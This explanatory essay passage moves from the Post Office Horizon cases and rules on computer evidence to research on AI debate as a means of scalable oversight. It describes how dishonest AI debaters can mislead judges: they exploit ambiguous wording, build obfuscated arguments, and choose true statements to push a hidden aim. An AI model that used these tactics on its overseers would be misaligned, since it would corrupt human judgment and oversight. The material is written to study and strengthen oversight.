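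Suing as a group made the costs bearable. In *Bates v Post Office*, 555 claimants, mostly subpostmasters, brought a joint action with money from a commercial litigation funder in return for a share of any winnings. Their expert, Jason Coyne, obtained Fujitsu's internal records of individual faults and its log of known errors, which the Post Office had at first argued was irrelevant. McLachlan had obtained neither.

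The two sides' experts agreed that there was strong evidence of 12 to 29 bugs that had caused lasting discrepancies in branch accounts. In the *Horizon Issues* judgment of December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser found that the version of Horizon in use until 2010 was not "remotely robust". He also found that Fujitsu staff could change a branch's transactions from outside the branch without the subpostmaster knowing, which the Post Office had denied for years.

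Other things besides access had changed since Misra's trial. The claimants now had a large legal team, a judge with long experience of technology disputes, and hundreds of cases to compare. Still, the expert evidence in 2019 depended heavily on records that Fujitsu had been keeping all along.

The Post Office settled for £57.75 million, but after legal costs and the funder's share, the claimants had about £12 million to divide. According to Parallel Parliament, Lord Beamish told the Lords in March 2026 that the Post Office had spent more than £100 million of public money on its side of the case. The Court of Appeal quashed Misra's conviction in 2021, and in 2024 Parliament passed an Act to quash most of the remaining convictions.

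### Hundreds of cases, each on its own

By 2010 a great many subpostmasters had reported shortfalls they could not explain. Many recall the Post Office's helpline telling them that nobody else was having problems. Each could see only their own branch, and each court usually heard only one case. Computer Weekly published the stories of seven subpostmasters in 2009, and the campaigner Alan Bates brought others together that year, but neither the magazine nor Bates had the fault logs.

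Guilty pleas kept many cases from being tested. Defendants often admitted false accounting so that the Post Office would drop the charge of theft, and in some cases the Post Office also required them not to blame Horizon. Their convictions then entered the court record without any complaint about the software.

Seeing the cases separately also made a bad argument seem convincing. Prosecutors could truthfully say that Horizon worked well in thousands of branches. Suppose that in one year theft causes a large shortfall in 50 of 10,000 branches, and a bug causes one in another 25. The bug has no effect in 99.75% of branches. But the Post Office prosecutes only where there is a large shortfall, and a third of those 75 subpostmasters are innocent. To estimate that share, someone needs to collect the unexplained shortfalls and investigate a sample without assuming theft. In 2019 the Post Office's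 expert offered a more elaborate statistical argument, that bugs could explain only a tiny part of the claimants' losses, and Fraser rejected it.

Related cases can also stay separate when different prosecutors bring them. Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reports that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters for benefits fraud with the Post Office's support. The department had still not finished reviewing those cases in late July 2026.

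People who use AI systems are similarly isolated. Each sees only their own conversations, so a wrong answer looks like bad luck or a badly worded question. The developer can compare reports from many users, but it may have reasons not to publicise what it finds. An overseer should therefore ask for reports of errors in other cases as well as an explanation of the disputed answer.

### Who should prove that the computer worked?

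In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption. Several proposals already existed. In 2020, Marshall and a group of computer scientists and lawyers had suggested a two-stage process that starts with disclosing known faults and requires proof of reliability only if the records raise a doubt. Alistair Kelman, a former barrister, proposes a standard document of seven statements about the system. A company would write six in advance and keep them up to date, and only the seventh would be specific to the case. In 2026, peers tried to amend the Victims and Courts Bill, first by restoring section 69 (Amendment 61) and then with a narrower rule (Amendment 21).

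| Rule or proposal | What the party relying on the computer must do | When |
|---|---|---|
| Section 69 or Amendment 61 | Show that the computer was working properly, or that any fault did not matter | In every case |
| The presumption | Prove that the computer was working | Only after the opponent produces evidence of a fault |
| Amendment 21 | Satisfy the court that the evidence is reliable | When the opponent makes a challenge that the court considers reasonable |
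| Marshall's group | Disclose known faults and related records, then prove reliability if they raise a doubt | Disclosure first, proof only if necessary |
| Kelman | Provide the seven statements | In every case, though most of the work is done in advance |

Successive ministers have objected that a heavier burden would slow ordinary cases. Baroness Levitt, the justice minister, accepted in February that the presumption can create an "enormous obstacle" for defendants. But she also warned, according to Parallel Parliament, that Amendment 61 could bring the criminal courts to a standstill, because it would cover text messages, medical records and printouts from the vehicle licensing agency. She saw a stronger case for a rule limited to convictions that depend solely or mainly on computer evidence. Such a rule might not cover even the Horizon cases, because a prosecutor could argue that a subpostmaster's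 false accounts were separate evidence of guilt.

Levitt's warning is a good argument against Amendment 61 but a much weaker one against Amendment 21, under which nobody would have to prove that a phone worked unless someone had a reasonable ground to dispute it. According to Parallel Parliament, Lord Arbuthnot also said that France, Germany and India have stricter rules and that their criminal courts still function. This suggests that such rules are workable, though not that they catch many errors. A certificate from someone who knows nothing about the bugs would be no better evidence than the store detective's assurance.

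The weakness of Amendment 21 is that a defendant needs some reason to make the challenge. Baroness Kidron asked how people could make their case without proper access to the system. The two-stage proposal handles this better, because the defence gets the fault records before it has to point to a fault. It should also cost little in most cases, since any competent software supplier already keeps such records. Kelman's plan has a similar advantage, and it puts the cost on the company that chose the software. But a company could repeat an inaccurate statement in hundreds of cases if nobody audits it.

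Any reform must also define what counts as computer evidence. The ministry wants to include what software generates and exclude what a device captures, such as photographs and emails. It classes breathalyser readouts as captured, but the coding error in New Jersey's Alcotest shows that a breathalyser's software can produce a wrong result. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research project on AI in criminal justice, draws a similar line between recordings and software-generated evidence, but also ranks systems from rule-based ones up to complex AI. Such a ranking would let a court demand more proof when a system's errors are harder to see.

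Chakrabarti withdrew Amendment 21 in March 2026 after Levitt indicated that she preferred to use the rules of criminal procedure. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) mention the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that uses computer output. The committee approved some draft changes for ministers to discuss with the peers, but these concern compliance with the existing hearsay law. The part of that law that deals specifically with machines covers whether a person supplied accurate information to the machine, but not whether the software then processed it correctly, which was the problem with Horizon.

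Procedure rules may also be limited in what they can do. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *12 June 2026 minutes* (2026) record its view that its rules cannot determine whether expert evidence is admissible, because that is a matter for the common law. The presumption is also common law, so abolishing it would probably take an Act of Parliament or a decision by a senior court. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), most of which took effect on 5 October, do not mention computer evidence. The presumption therefore remains in force more than a year and a half after the call for evidence closed.

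### Two American scores

US courts have faced the same problem with scores that predict or rate what people do. Eric Loomis, the defendant in the Wisconsin case *State v. Loomis* (2016), pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates whether someone will reoffend, which rated Loomis a high risk. The company behind COMPAS would not reveal how the program weighed its inputs, and Loomis argued that this denied him due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure.

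The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him. It noted that the score drew on public records and his own questionnaire answers, which he could check for errors. The sentencing judge had other reasons for the sentence, and the court held that a score must not decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. It also required future reports to carry warnings, including that the weights are secret and that some studies suggest the program may rate too many minority offenders as high risk.

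Checking the inputs would have caught a wrong date of birth or somebody else's conviction. It could not have shown whether the program gave too much weight to a correct answer, or whether it worked for people in Wisconsin, where nobody had completed a validation study. The warnings give a judge reason to be careful but no guidance on how far to discount the score.

Teachers in Houston had more success in court. Their school district scored them with software from the company SAS that compared their pupils' test results with predicted ones, and it treated low scores as grounds for dismissal. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston ISD* (2017), a federal judge found that the teachers had no meaningful way to make sure that the district had calculated their scores correctly. Each score depended on data about other teachers, so a teacher could not verify her score from her own records.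 The district did not audit the scores, and it resisted correcting individual mistakes because that would have meant rerunning the whole analysis.

The judge wrote that if a public agency relies on secret algorithms in a way that violates due process, the proper remedy is to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact". He did not order SAS to publish its method. This remedy avoids much of the argument about source code, because the company can keep its secret but the agency then cannot use the score to dismiss people.

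The ruling only allowed the teachers' due process claim to go to trial. The district then settled, agreeing not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify and to pay $237,000 towards their legal fees. Two differences between the cases help to explain the results. The district built a dismissal policy around its scores, whereas COMPAS was one factor among several in Loomis's sentencing. The teachers also had a union that could pay for an expert and show how the scores worked across the district, while Loomis was challenging a single score.

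### A right to an explanation

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, people subject to certain fully automated decisions can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" without first bringing a lawsuit. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit check rated her as not creditworthy enough.

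The court held that the credit agency must explain the procedure and principles it applied to her data, in a form she can understand. A complex formula does not meet this requirement, but telling her how different personal data would have changed the result may. If the agency claims a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much she can see. A national law cannot exempt all trade secrets from disclosure.

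The explanation is meant to let her contest the decision, which she has a separate right to do under the regulation. If the agency tells her that a higher income would have led to approval, she can check whether it recorded her income correctly. If the explanation cites an unpaid debt, she can show that she paid it or that it was someone else's. She can also argue that a factor is irrelevant, or that the explanation does not fit the result.

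The request is normally free, and so is a complaint to a data protection authority. This matters when the contract is worth €10 a month, because hiring a software expert to dispute it would make no sense. But the woman's dispute still took years, and a company that knows this can give a poor first answer at little risk.

These rights mainly cover decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. A company might try to avoid them by having an employee approve each result. The court partly closed this gap in 2023, when it held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. The EU's AI Act also provides for explanations of some decisions that people make using high-risk AI systems.

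An explanation can also be accurate and easy to understand without helping the person affected test the claim. The Post Office could have told Misra that Horizon calculates a shortfall by subtracting the cash she counted from the cash the branch should hold, and that there would have been no shortfall if she had counted £75,000 more. But she disputed how much the branch should have held, and she needed Fujitsu's fault records to test that figure.

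## Why should opposed AI debaters bring out the truth?

Seema Misra's trial had opposing experts, and the jury still convicted her of stealing money that may never have gone missing. In 1986, the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts worked out when such a contest should lead to the right answer. Their article, *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, models a decision-maker who depends on people with a stake in the decision. These people can withhold what they know but cannot lie, for example because somebody could check what they say.

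If only one party has the information, the decision-maker has to be shrewd. A car buyer should be suspicious if a dealer doesn't mention the car's accident record, since a dealer with a clean record would show it. A naive buyer would miss this. Milgrom and Roberts showed that competition between opposed parties can protect a naive decision-maker. Suppose the right award in a lawsuit is £60,000. If the judge is leaning towards £40,000, the claimant has a reason to produce the missing evidence, and if towards £80,000, the defendant does.

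This requires the parties to have the evidence and to be able to prove what it shows. It also requires that, for every wrong decision the judge might make, at least one informed party prefers the right one. Misra's trial did not meet the first condition, because her expert did not have Fujitsu's fault records. The second is not met when both sides want to hide the same thing, as when a divorcing couple fight over money but both keep quiet about income they never declared for tax.

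Two copies of an AI model have much the same information, and letting only one of them win gives them opposed interests. But nothing prevents an AI system from lying, and the judge often can't check what it says. Much of the theory of AI debate concerns how to do without Milgrom and Roberts's assumption that nobody lies.

### How a debate narrows the dispute

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a game for two AI systems and a human judge. Both systems see a question, state an answer, and then take turns making short statements. The judge decides which of them said the most true and useful things, and one side's gain is the other's loss. Developers would train the systems by having them play many times, and the trained system could then answer questions without a debate. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

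"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two AIs debating where a judge should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A complete comparison would cover the weather, the beaches, the cost and much else, but the debate skips all of this because each debater goes straight to what it considers the other's weakest point. If both are good at this, the one line of argument they follow is evidence about all the others they could have followed.

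Counting primes shows more exactly how this helps a judge with little time. There are six primes from 1 to 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but suppose Alice claims there are seven. She has to say how many are in each half of the range, and her two numbers must add up to seven, so at least one of them is wrong. Bob picks a half with a wrong count, and Alice has to divide that half in the same way.

| Range in dispute | Primes in it | Alice's claim | How she divides it |
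|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 6 | 7 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 2 | 3 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 1 | 2 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 0 | 1 | 15 is prime, 16 is not |

The judge now only has to notice that 15 is 3 times 5. If Alice had told the truth at the start, Bob would have had no false number to pick. It takes four halvings to get from 16 numbers to one, 20 from about a million, and 100 from a range far too large for any computer to search one number at a time.

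Irving and colleagues generalised this with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. They replaced the judge with a computer program *H* that has to finish in a reasonable time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question *q*. If one AI simply hands over evidence *x*, the judge can settle the problems for which good evidence is easy to check, a class called NP. If Bob may reply with *y*, Alice wins when

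there is an *x* such that, for every *y*, *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1

where 1 means that the judge accepts Alice's answer. Every further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". With enough turns, the judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Examples include counting the primes below a huge number and playing Go perfectly with a limit on the number of moves.

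The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power, and that the judge applies *H* without mistakes. Irving and colleagues presented it as an analogy and said that only experiments could show whether debate works with people. They also worried that a judge may not accept a true premise that both debaters take for granted. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) cites later theoretical work in which systematic errors by the judge let a dishonest debater win.

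The game also differs from a trial in that AI debaters can choose their answers, and may choose the same one, whereas a defence lawyer must defend the client. Irving and colleagues hoped that training would therefore not need to reward anyone for defending a falsehood. They also wanted judges to treat a single proven flaw as decisive, even if the rest of the argument sounded good. This is less natural when a conclusion rests on many weak pieces of evidence, any one of which could be wrong without overturning it. For such cases they suggested that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater who made it overstated that confidence.

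### Pinning down what a debater meant

The prime-counting debate works because everyone agrees on what each number means. *Writeup* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes OpenAI experiments in which people served as both debaters and judges, using physics puzzles that the debaters understood and the judges didn't. Dishonest debaters dodged questions, pretended to misunderstand them and steered the discussion away from their weak points. The researchers then made each round focus on one disputed claim, and the dishonest debaters exploited ambiguous wording.

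Suppose Alice says there are five primes up to 10, when there are four. She says three are "between 0 and 5" and two are "between 5 and 10". If Bob disputes the first number, she lists 2, 3 and 5. If he disputes the second, she lists 5 and 7. Each answer is defensible, but she has counted 5 twice.

The same thing happened in a debate about an iceberg with air trapped inside it. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. The ice alone does take up more space under the water after the air escapes, but the ice and air pocket together displaced the same amount before, so nothing spills. The debater could use "displacement" to mean the underwater volume of the ice alone when defending one step, and of the ice and air together when defending the other. An honest debater could explain the trick, but not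 always within the few hundred characters the judge would read.

The researchers' solution was a form of cross-examination. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of the debater at that moment. The opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument is now in dispute, so it can't choose the more convenient meaning. If Alice's copy says that "between 5 and 10" excludes 5, Bob attacks her claim that there are two primes in that range. If the copy says the range includes 5, he attacks the way she added the two ranges together. If Alice herself now gives a different meaning, he shows the judge both answers.

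This resembles impeachment with a prior inconsistent statement, but it is more powerful. The lawyers in *California v. Green* could confront Melvin Porter with his earlier accounts only because he happened to have given them. Bob can wait until he knows which point matters, then get an earlier statement about exactly that point from the copy. The copy also answers without knowing what the statement will be tested against, much like a suspect whose interviewer has not yet mentioned the fingerprints.

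Developers can easily do this with a language model by deleting the later messages and asking the question again. Human debaters can't erase what they remember, so the researchers suggested teams of two, in which one partner leaves the room and later answers the same question after seeing only the earlier part of the debate. The opposing team sees both answers and wins if it can tell which came from the partner who stayed. The researchers hadn't tested this. It also has an obvious weakness, because a team that expects to lose can demand the check and win half the time by guessing.

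Even with AI debaters, inconsistency doesn't prove dishonesty, because a model's answers vary from run to run. Bob can ask several fresh copies of the model and see which answer is most common, but an honest debater whose answers vary a lot would still look dishonest.

### What separation can prove

Investigators have long questioned suspects separately for much the same reason. In the late 1980s, computer scientists formalised the idea as the multi-prover interactive proof. Two provers, who may both be lying, agree on a story in advance. They then can't communicate, and a verifier questions each of them.

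Suppose two provers claim that they can colour a map with three colours so that no neighbouring countries match, which is impossible for some maps. The verifier picks a border at random and asks the first prover for the colours of the countries on either side. It then asks the second prover for the colour of one of them. A single prover could lie by inventing two different colours for each border and changing its answers from one border to the next. But the second prover doesn't know which border the verifier picked, so it effectively has to stick to one colouring of the whole map. If no valid colouring exists, that colouring must give two neighbouring countries the same colour. When the verifier picks their border, the first prover has to give two different colours and will contradict the second at least half the time.

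On an impossible map with 50 borders, each round therefore has at least a 1 in 100 chance of catching the liars. Their chance of getting through 500 rounds without being caught is less than 1%.

László Babai, Lance Fortnow and Carsten Lund proved in 1991 that two separated provers can convince a verifier of anything in NEXP. If the verifier can check any small part of a proof, this class includes claims whose proofs are exponentially long, which can be far too long to write down. According to *Writeup*, cross-examination also extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP. In both cases, separation forces a liar to answer as if a fixed proof existed.

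Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that a single prover, with no opponent, can convince a verifier of anything in PSPACE, the full range of problems that basic debate can settle. But his method needs the problem to have a precise mathematical definition. As Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), his theorem fails when a computation has to consult a black box, which answers questions but has workings that nobody can write down. Human judgment is a black box in this sense. If the task is to draft a fair contract, no formula defines "fair", so the verifier has to ask people.

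An opponent also saves the verifier from relying on luck. In the map example, the verifier needed hundreds of random checks because the bad border could be anywhere. If Bob knows where it is, he can point to it.

### When nobody can find the flaw

However, Bob may not know where Alice's argument goes wrong. Suppose she gives a false argument with 100 steps, one of which is wrong, and the judge has time to check one step. Alice loses if Bob can identify the bad step, but if he can only guess, she wins 99 times out of 100.

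The judge also learns very little from a check that finds nothing wrong. If the judge initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the argument contains a bad step, one random check that finds nothing wrong lowers this to 49.7%. To have a 95% chance of finding the bad step, the judge would have to check 95 of the 100 steps.

Bob can truthfully say that there must be a mistake somewhere. But a dishonest Bob could say the same about an argument with no mistakes, so the judge has to decide who bears the burden of proof. Nearly all false arguments of this kind succeed if Alice wins unless Bob finds the flaw, and all true ones fail if Bob can win just by asserting that there is one. The Third Circuit faced a similar choice over coding errors that TrueAllele might have contained but no one had identified, and it ruled in the program's favor.

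Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, called this the obfuscated arguments problem. It can arise even when both debaters are certain that the conclusion is false. A quick test can show that a very large number is not prime without finding any of its factors. A dishonest debater can still claim that it has no factors below some number *X* and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but an opponent who could reliably say which would be able to factor the number, and much of internet security depends on that being extremely hard. (Barnes and Christiano thought a judge could learn to distrust this particular argument, because it looks so different from an honest one.)

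More worryingly, they thought they could construct such arguments for every physics question they had been studying. Starting with an answer that may be false, the debater looks for a smaller claim that would probably be true if the answer were right and would have about an even chance of being true if the answer were wrong. The debater argues that this claim is true and that it supports the answer, then defends each of those two parts in the same way. At every level, the opponent has to guess which part contains the mistake. If the two parts are equally likely to contain it, the chance of guessing correctly ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024.

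A judge can't reject arguments for being long, because honest ones can be long too. When Barnes and Christiano began writing out honest arguments for two of the puzzles, one reached about 30 claims and was less than half finished. Experts also often know more than they can demonstrate step by step. A physicist may be sure that an argument is wrong because it would allow perpetual motion, but still be unable to find the error.

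Some arguments are safer because their conclusions hold even if a few of the supporting claims are false. Suppose a conclusion is false only if at least ten of its 100 supporting claims are false. If it is false, a judge who checks 20 of the claims at random will find a false one about 90% of the time. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can be trusted only with arguments that are small enough to search or robust enough that a few errors don't matter. They also thought many important decisions cannot be justified by either kind.

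### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras's 2023 protocol, doubly-efficient debate, deals with the problem by requiring Alice to write out her whole argument in steps that a person could check. Bob reads all of it and points to a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks that step. In the 100-step example, Bob would now examine all 100 steps himself. This works because no step may depend on an argument that hasn't been written down. The honest debater needs only a reasonable amount of computing power, even against a liar with unlimited computing power.

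Their example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out a study because of a serious flaw and predicts that 75% of people would agree the flaw is serious. If Bob disputes this, the judge asks human raters, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

The protocol also fixes a problem with chance events that Irving and colleagues left open. A dishonest debater who simulates 100 rolls of a die could report a six every time, and each roll would be plausible by itself. In the new protocol, each debater gets a random number from a separate copy of the other. The two numbers together determine the result, so neither side controls it.

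This approach makes several demands:

- A complete argument that a person could check must exist, and it must be short enough for Alice to write out.
- The debaters must be able to predict human judgments very accurately.
- When human judgments vary, small changes in them must not add up to a large change in the conclusion.

The third demand is that if the probability of a "yes" from the raters shifts by at most one percentage point on every question, the probability of the final answer shifts by less than *K* points. The number of human judgments needed grows with the square of *K*. It doesn't grow with the length of the argument, which is the protocol's main attraction, but it can still be large. With *K* = 1, the judge has to detect errors of about a sixth of a percentage point in Alice's prediction, and the published formula requires roughly 20 million human judgments to settle one disputed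 step. A better protocol or proof might need far fewer. If raters always give the same answer to the same question, there is no need to ask it repeatedly.

### Making the opponent estimate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, wanted to avoid writing out the whole argument. In their protocol, Bob no longer has to find the flaw:

1. Alice divides her claim into a few smaller ones.
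2. Bob says how likely each of them is to be true.
3. Alice picks one to examine further and says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat this until they reach a question for human judgment. Alice earns points when she correctly says which way Bob was wrong, and she earns more for larger errors.

Suppose again that one of 100 steps is false and neither debater knows which. Bob can say that each step is 99% likely to be true. Whichever step Alice picks will probably turn out to be true, so Bob's estimate will be off by only one percentage point. She earns almost nothing, whereas in ordinary debate she would have won. More generally, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that Bob, using somewhat more computing than Alice, can choose estimates that she can't reliably improve on.

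However, Bob can give the same estimates for an honest argument. If each of 100 steps has a 1% chance of being false, and no two are ever false together, the chance that some step is false is 100 × 1%, or 100%. Bob can therefore doubt each step only slightly and still completely disbelieve the conclusion. The proof that an honest Alice wins requires her to have a less fragile argument, one that is ρ-stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each smaller claim has a probability of at most *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most *ρε* of changing.

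For a chain of 100 steps that must all be true, *ρ* is 100. For a conclusion that depends on whether most studies found that a drug works, *ρ* is only 4 if two-thirds of them did. An honest Alice is guaranteed an average reward of at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1), where *d* is the number of levels in the argument. With three levels, that is 1/256 when *ρ* is 4 and 1/100,000,000 when *ρ* is 100. The smaller this guaranteed reward, the more computing Bob needs to prevent a dishonest Alice from earning as much. The computing he needs also grows so steeply with the number of claims he has to estimate together that Alice can offer only a few at a time.

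Alice must also know the answers to all her smaller claims, not just the main one, and training must bring both systems close to their best strategies, which the theorem doesn't guarantee. The theorem's first version defined stability incorrectly. Three of the authors found the error, and a version dated July 2026 corrects it.

Prover-estimator debate thus settles the burden-of-proof question in Bob's favour. It rejects all fragile arguments because it can't tell the true ones from the false ones. This is sensible if accepting a false claim is much worse than rejecting a true one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues add that people should be suspicious anyway of a conclusion that depends on the exact combination of many uncertain claims. But if Barnes and Christiano are right about how many important decisions lack robust arguments, an overseer relying on this protocol would have to leave a lot of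 them unsettled.

### How much does the judge have to read?

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how few bits (single yes-or-no symbols) of a debate the judge needs to read. In the basic protocol, Alice writes out every step of a computation and Bob gives the location of a mistake. The judge reads the location, then Alice's result at that step and the two values it depends on. For a computation with *s* steps, the location takes log₂ *s* bits and the result and two values take one bit each. The judge therefore reads about 23 bits for a computation with a million steps.

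They conclude that for a question containing a million bits of information, the judge needs to read only about 20, however complex the problem. By their own formula that is somewhat optimistic, since a computation with a trillion steps could need 43, but this difference matters much less than the assumption that the debaters are all-powerful. Under that assumption, Bob always knows where the mistake is, so obfuscated arguments can't occur. If Bob could only guess, reading so few bits would be of little help to the judge. Reading a bit is also much easier than judging whether a contract is fair. The researchers list both limited debaters and questions about human values as open problems. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) starts from the problem of human values and treats human judgment as a source that the protocol should consult as rarely as possible.

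### True statements with another purpose

Even a debate that reaches the right verdict can affect the judge in other ways. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater can usually win with many different sets of true statements. It can choose among them to serve another aim, such as changing what the judge believes about a question outside the debate. A debater defending a new drug, for instance, might win with accurate examples that all make one manufacturer look careless.

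Holland and colleagues studied this in the 2023 protocol, which accepts Alice's probabilities if they are close enough to the truth. She can shift each one slightly without losing, and the pattern of shifts can convey information unrelated to the question. Each round conveys little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They propose checking for errors that consistently go in the same direction over several rounds, which leaves her less room to do this but gives the judge more work. Their model measures how much information the debate reveals, so it doesn't show whether a human judge would notice that information or be misled by it.

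Milgrom and Roberts's second condition helps explain why an opponent may not prevent this. Bob wants Alice to lose, which gives him a reason to expose anything that could change the verdict, but no reason to object to a side effect that doesn't affect it. If he is a copy of the same model, he may even have the same hidden aim, like the couple who both want to hide their income from the tax office.

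### Questioning one AI without an opponent

Most people who doubt an AI system's answer have no second system to argue against it, so they ask more questions. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, worked out when this gives the kind of guarantee that an interactive proof does. The person keeps questioning the AI about one fixed claim and checks the details it supplies. They reject the claim if any check fails and accept it once enough checks have passed. The crucial requirement is a known limit on how often a false claim can pass each check, whatever the AI says.

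One example is a conference schedule that an AI system claims has no conflicts. Suppose it breaks one of the 20 requirements it has to meet. An organiser who picks a requirement at random and checks it against fixed records has a 1 in 20 chance of finding the conflict, and no clever answer from the AI can reduce that chance. If the organiser picks at random again for each check, it takes 59 checks to bring the risk of accepting the schedule below 5%, so it would be quicker to check all 20 requirements once.

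Random checks are much more useful when a false claim would fail a large share of them. For example, one random test of whether two large tables of numbers were multiplied correctly catches a wrong result at least half the time. Running it five times leaves at most a 1 in 32 chance of missing the error and takes much less work than redoing the multiplication.

More checks also give people more chances to reject a true claim by mistake. If the organiser wrongly fails 2% of correct answers, a true claim has a 90% chance of passing five checks but only a 30% chance of passing 59. Zhang and colleagues show that splitting a review into small checks helps only if each check becomes easy enough to offset the extra chances for error.

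The guarantee doesn't cover every claim an overseer would want it to. For example, nobody knows what share of follow-up questions would expose a false claim that a medicine is safe for children. A person can still ask the AI to explain its reasoning, and the explanation may suggest something to check, but it does not count as evidence under this protocol, however convincing it sounds.

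## Do AI debates help judges reach the right answer?

Researchers have tested debate in many experiments, with people or weaker AI models as judges. Debate made judges more accurate in some experiments, made no difference in others, and occasionally made them less accurate.

Researchers usually test debate on questions whose answers they know, and compare it with consultancy, in which the judge hears from only one side. They have the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes the consultant will do no better than guessing.

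### A story the judge can't read

The test is meaningful only if the debaters know or understand something that the judge doesn't. In one setup, described in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the debaters read a short story of 5,000 to 8,000 words and argue over a question about it. The judge can't read the story but sees quotations that the debaters choose from it, which the system certifies as genuine.

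The experiments that Carro and colleagues summarise had mixed results. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not make judges more accurate. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger AI models helped weaker judges, especially when the researchers optimised the debaters for persuasiveness. But that same year, a Google DeepMind team led by Zachary Kenton found that when the judge could see the whole problem, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

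The certified quotations probably explain much of this difference. If the story says that the butler left at noon, the honest debater can quote the sentence, and the dishonest one has nothing to quote in reply. Such debates come close to meeting Milgrom and Roberts's condition that nobody can lie about the evidence. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) points out that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage too, which suggests that the debaters were partly finding evidence for the judge. An overseer checking a computer program can usually read all of it, but the difficulty is telling whether it works.

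### People who already have an opinion

Carro and colleagues did without a hidden text and chose topics that most people know little about. A participant might first have to say which of two things happened in the 1970s: that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, or that it paid for exploratory research and then lost interest. The participant then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three turns of up to 100 words each, and answered again. (The first statement is the true one.)

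The study collected 507 judgments across five conditions. In the main debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a consultant, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, although people became more confident.

The rise under debate is statistically significant, but it probably overstates how well debate works. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, of whom 38 were right at first and 53 afterwards. Because the group began well below 50%, ignoring the debate and guessing again would also have improved its accuracy on average. The final score of 53 out of 92 is not clearly better than tossing a coin. Two other groups read debates of the same kind before discussing them, and the reading raised their accuracy from 52% to 63% and from 50% to 54%. Together, the three groups improved from about 48% to about 59%, which is a smaller gain but much less likely to be due to chance.

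Of the people who were at least 75% confident after a debate, 74% were right, compared with 61% of everyone in the groups the researchers analysed. An overseer could use this by accepting the confident verdicts and sending the others to someone else.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) studied judges with stronger opinions. Half of the 68 judges accepted mainstream scientific views about COVID-19, and half were sceptical of them. They judged specific claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical ones, and could question the AI systems, which were copies of GPT-4o with reference sources to cite. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancy sessions.

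Among people with mainstream views, debate did better than consultancy because it overturned fewer right answers. Both methods corrected a little over 40% of this group's wrong answers, but consultancy overturned 36% of their right answers, compared with 13% for debate. Cross-examined eyewitnesses lost accuracy in much the same way. Both methods helped the sceptics, and the gap of about five points between the methods could be due to chance.

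True advice was more persuasive than false advice even without an opponent. When the consultant argued against a judge's wrong answer, 75% of judges switched, compared with 51% when it argued against a right one. But more judges started out right than wrong, so false advice could mislead more judges than true advice could correct.

Debate also gave judges a more realistic idea of how much they knew. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the actual outcome, where lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancy. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, so judges in the consultancy condition did worse than if they had given that answer every time.

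### An adviser who is usually right

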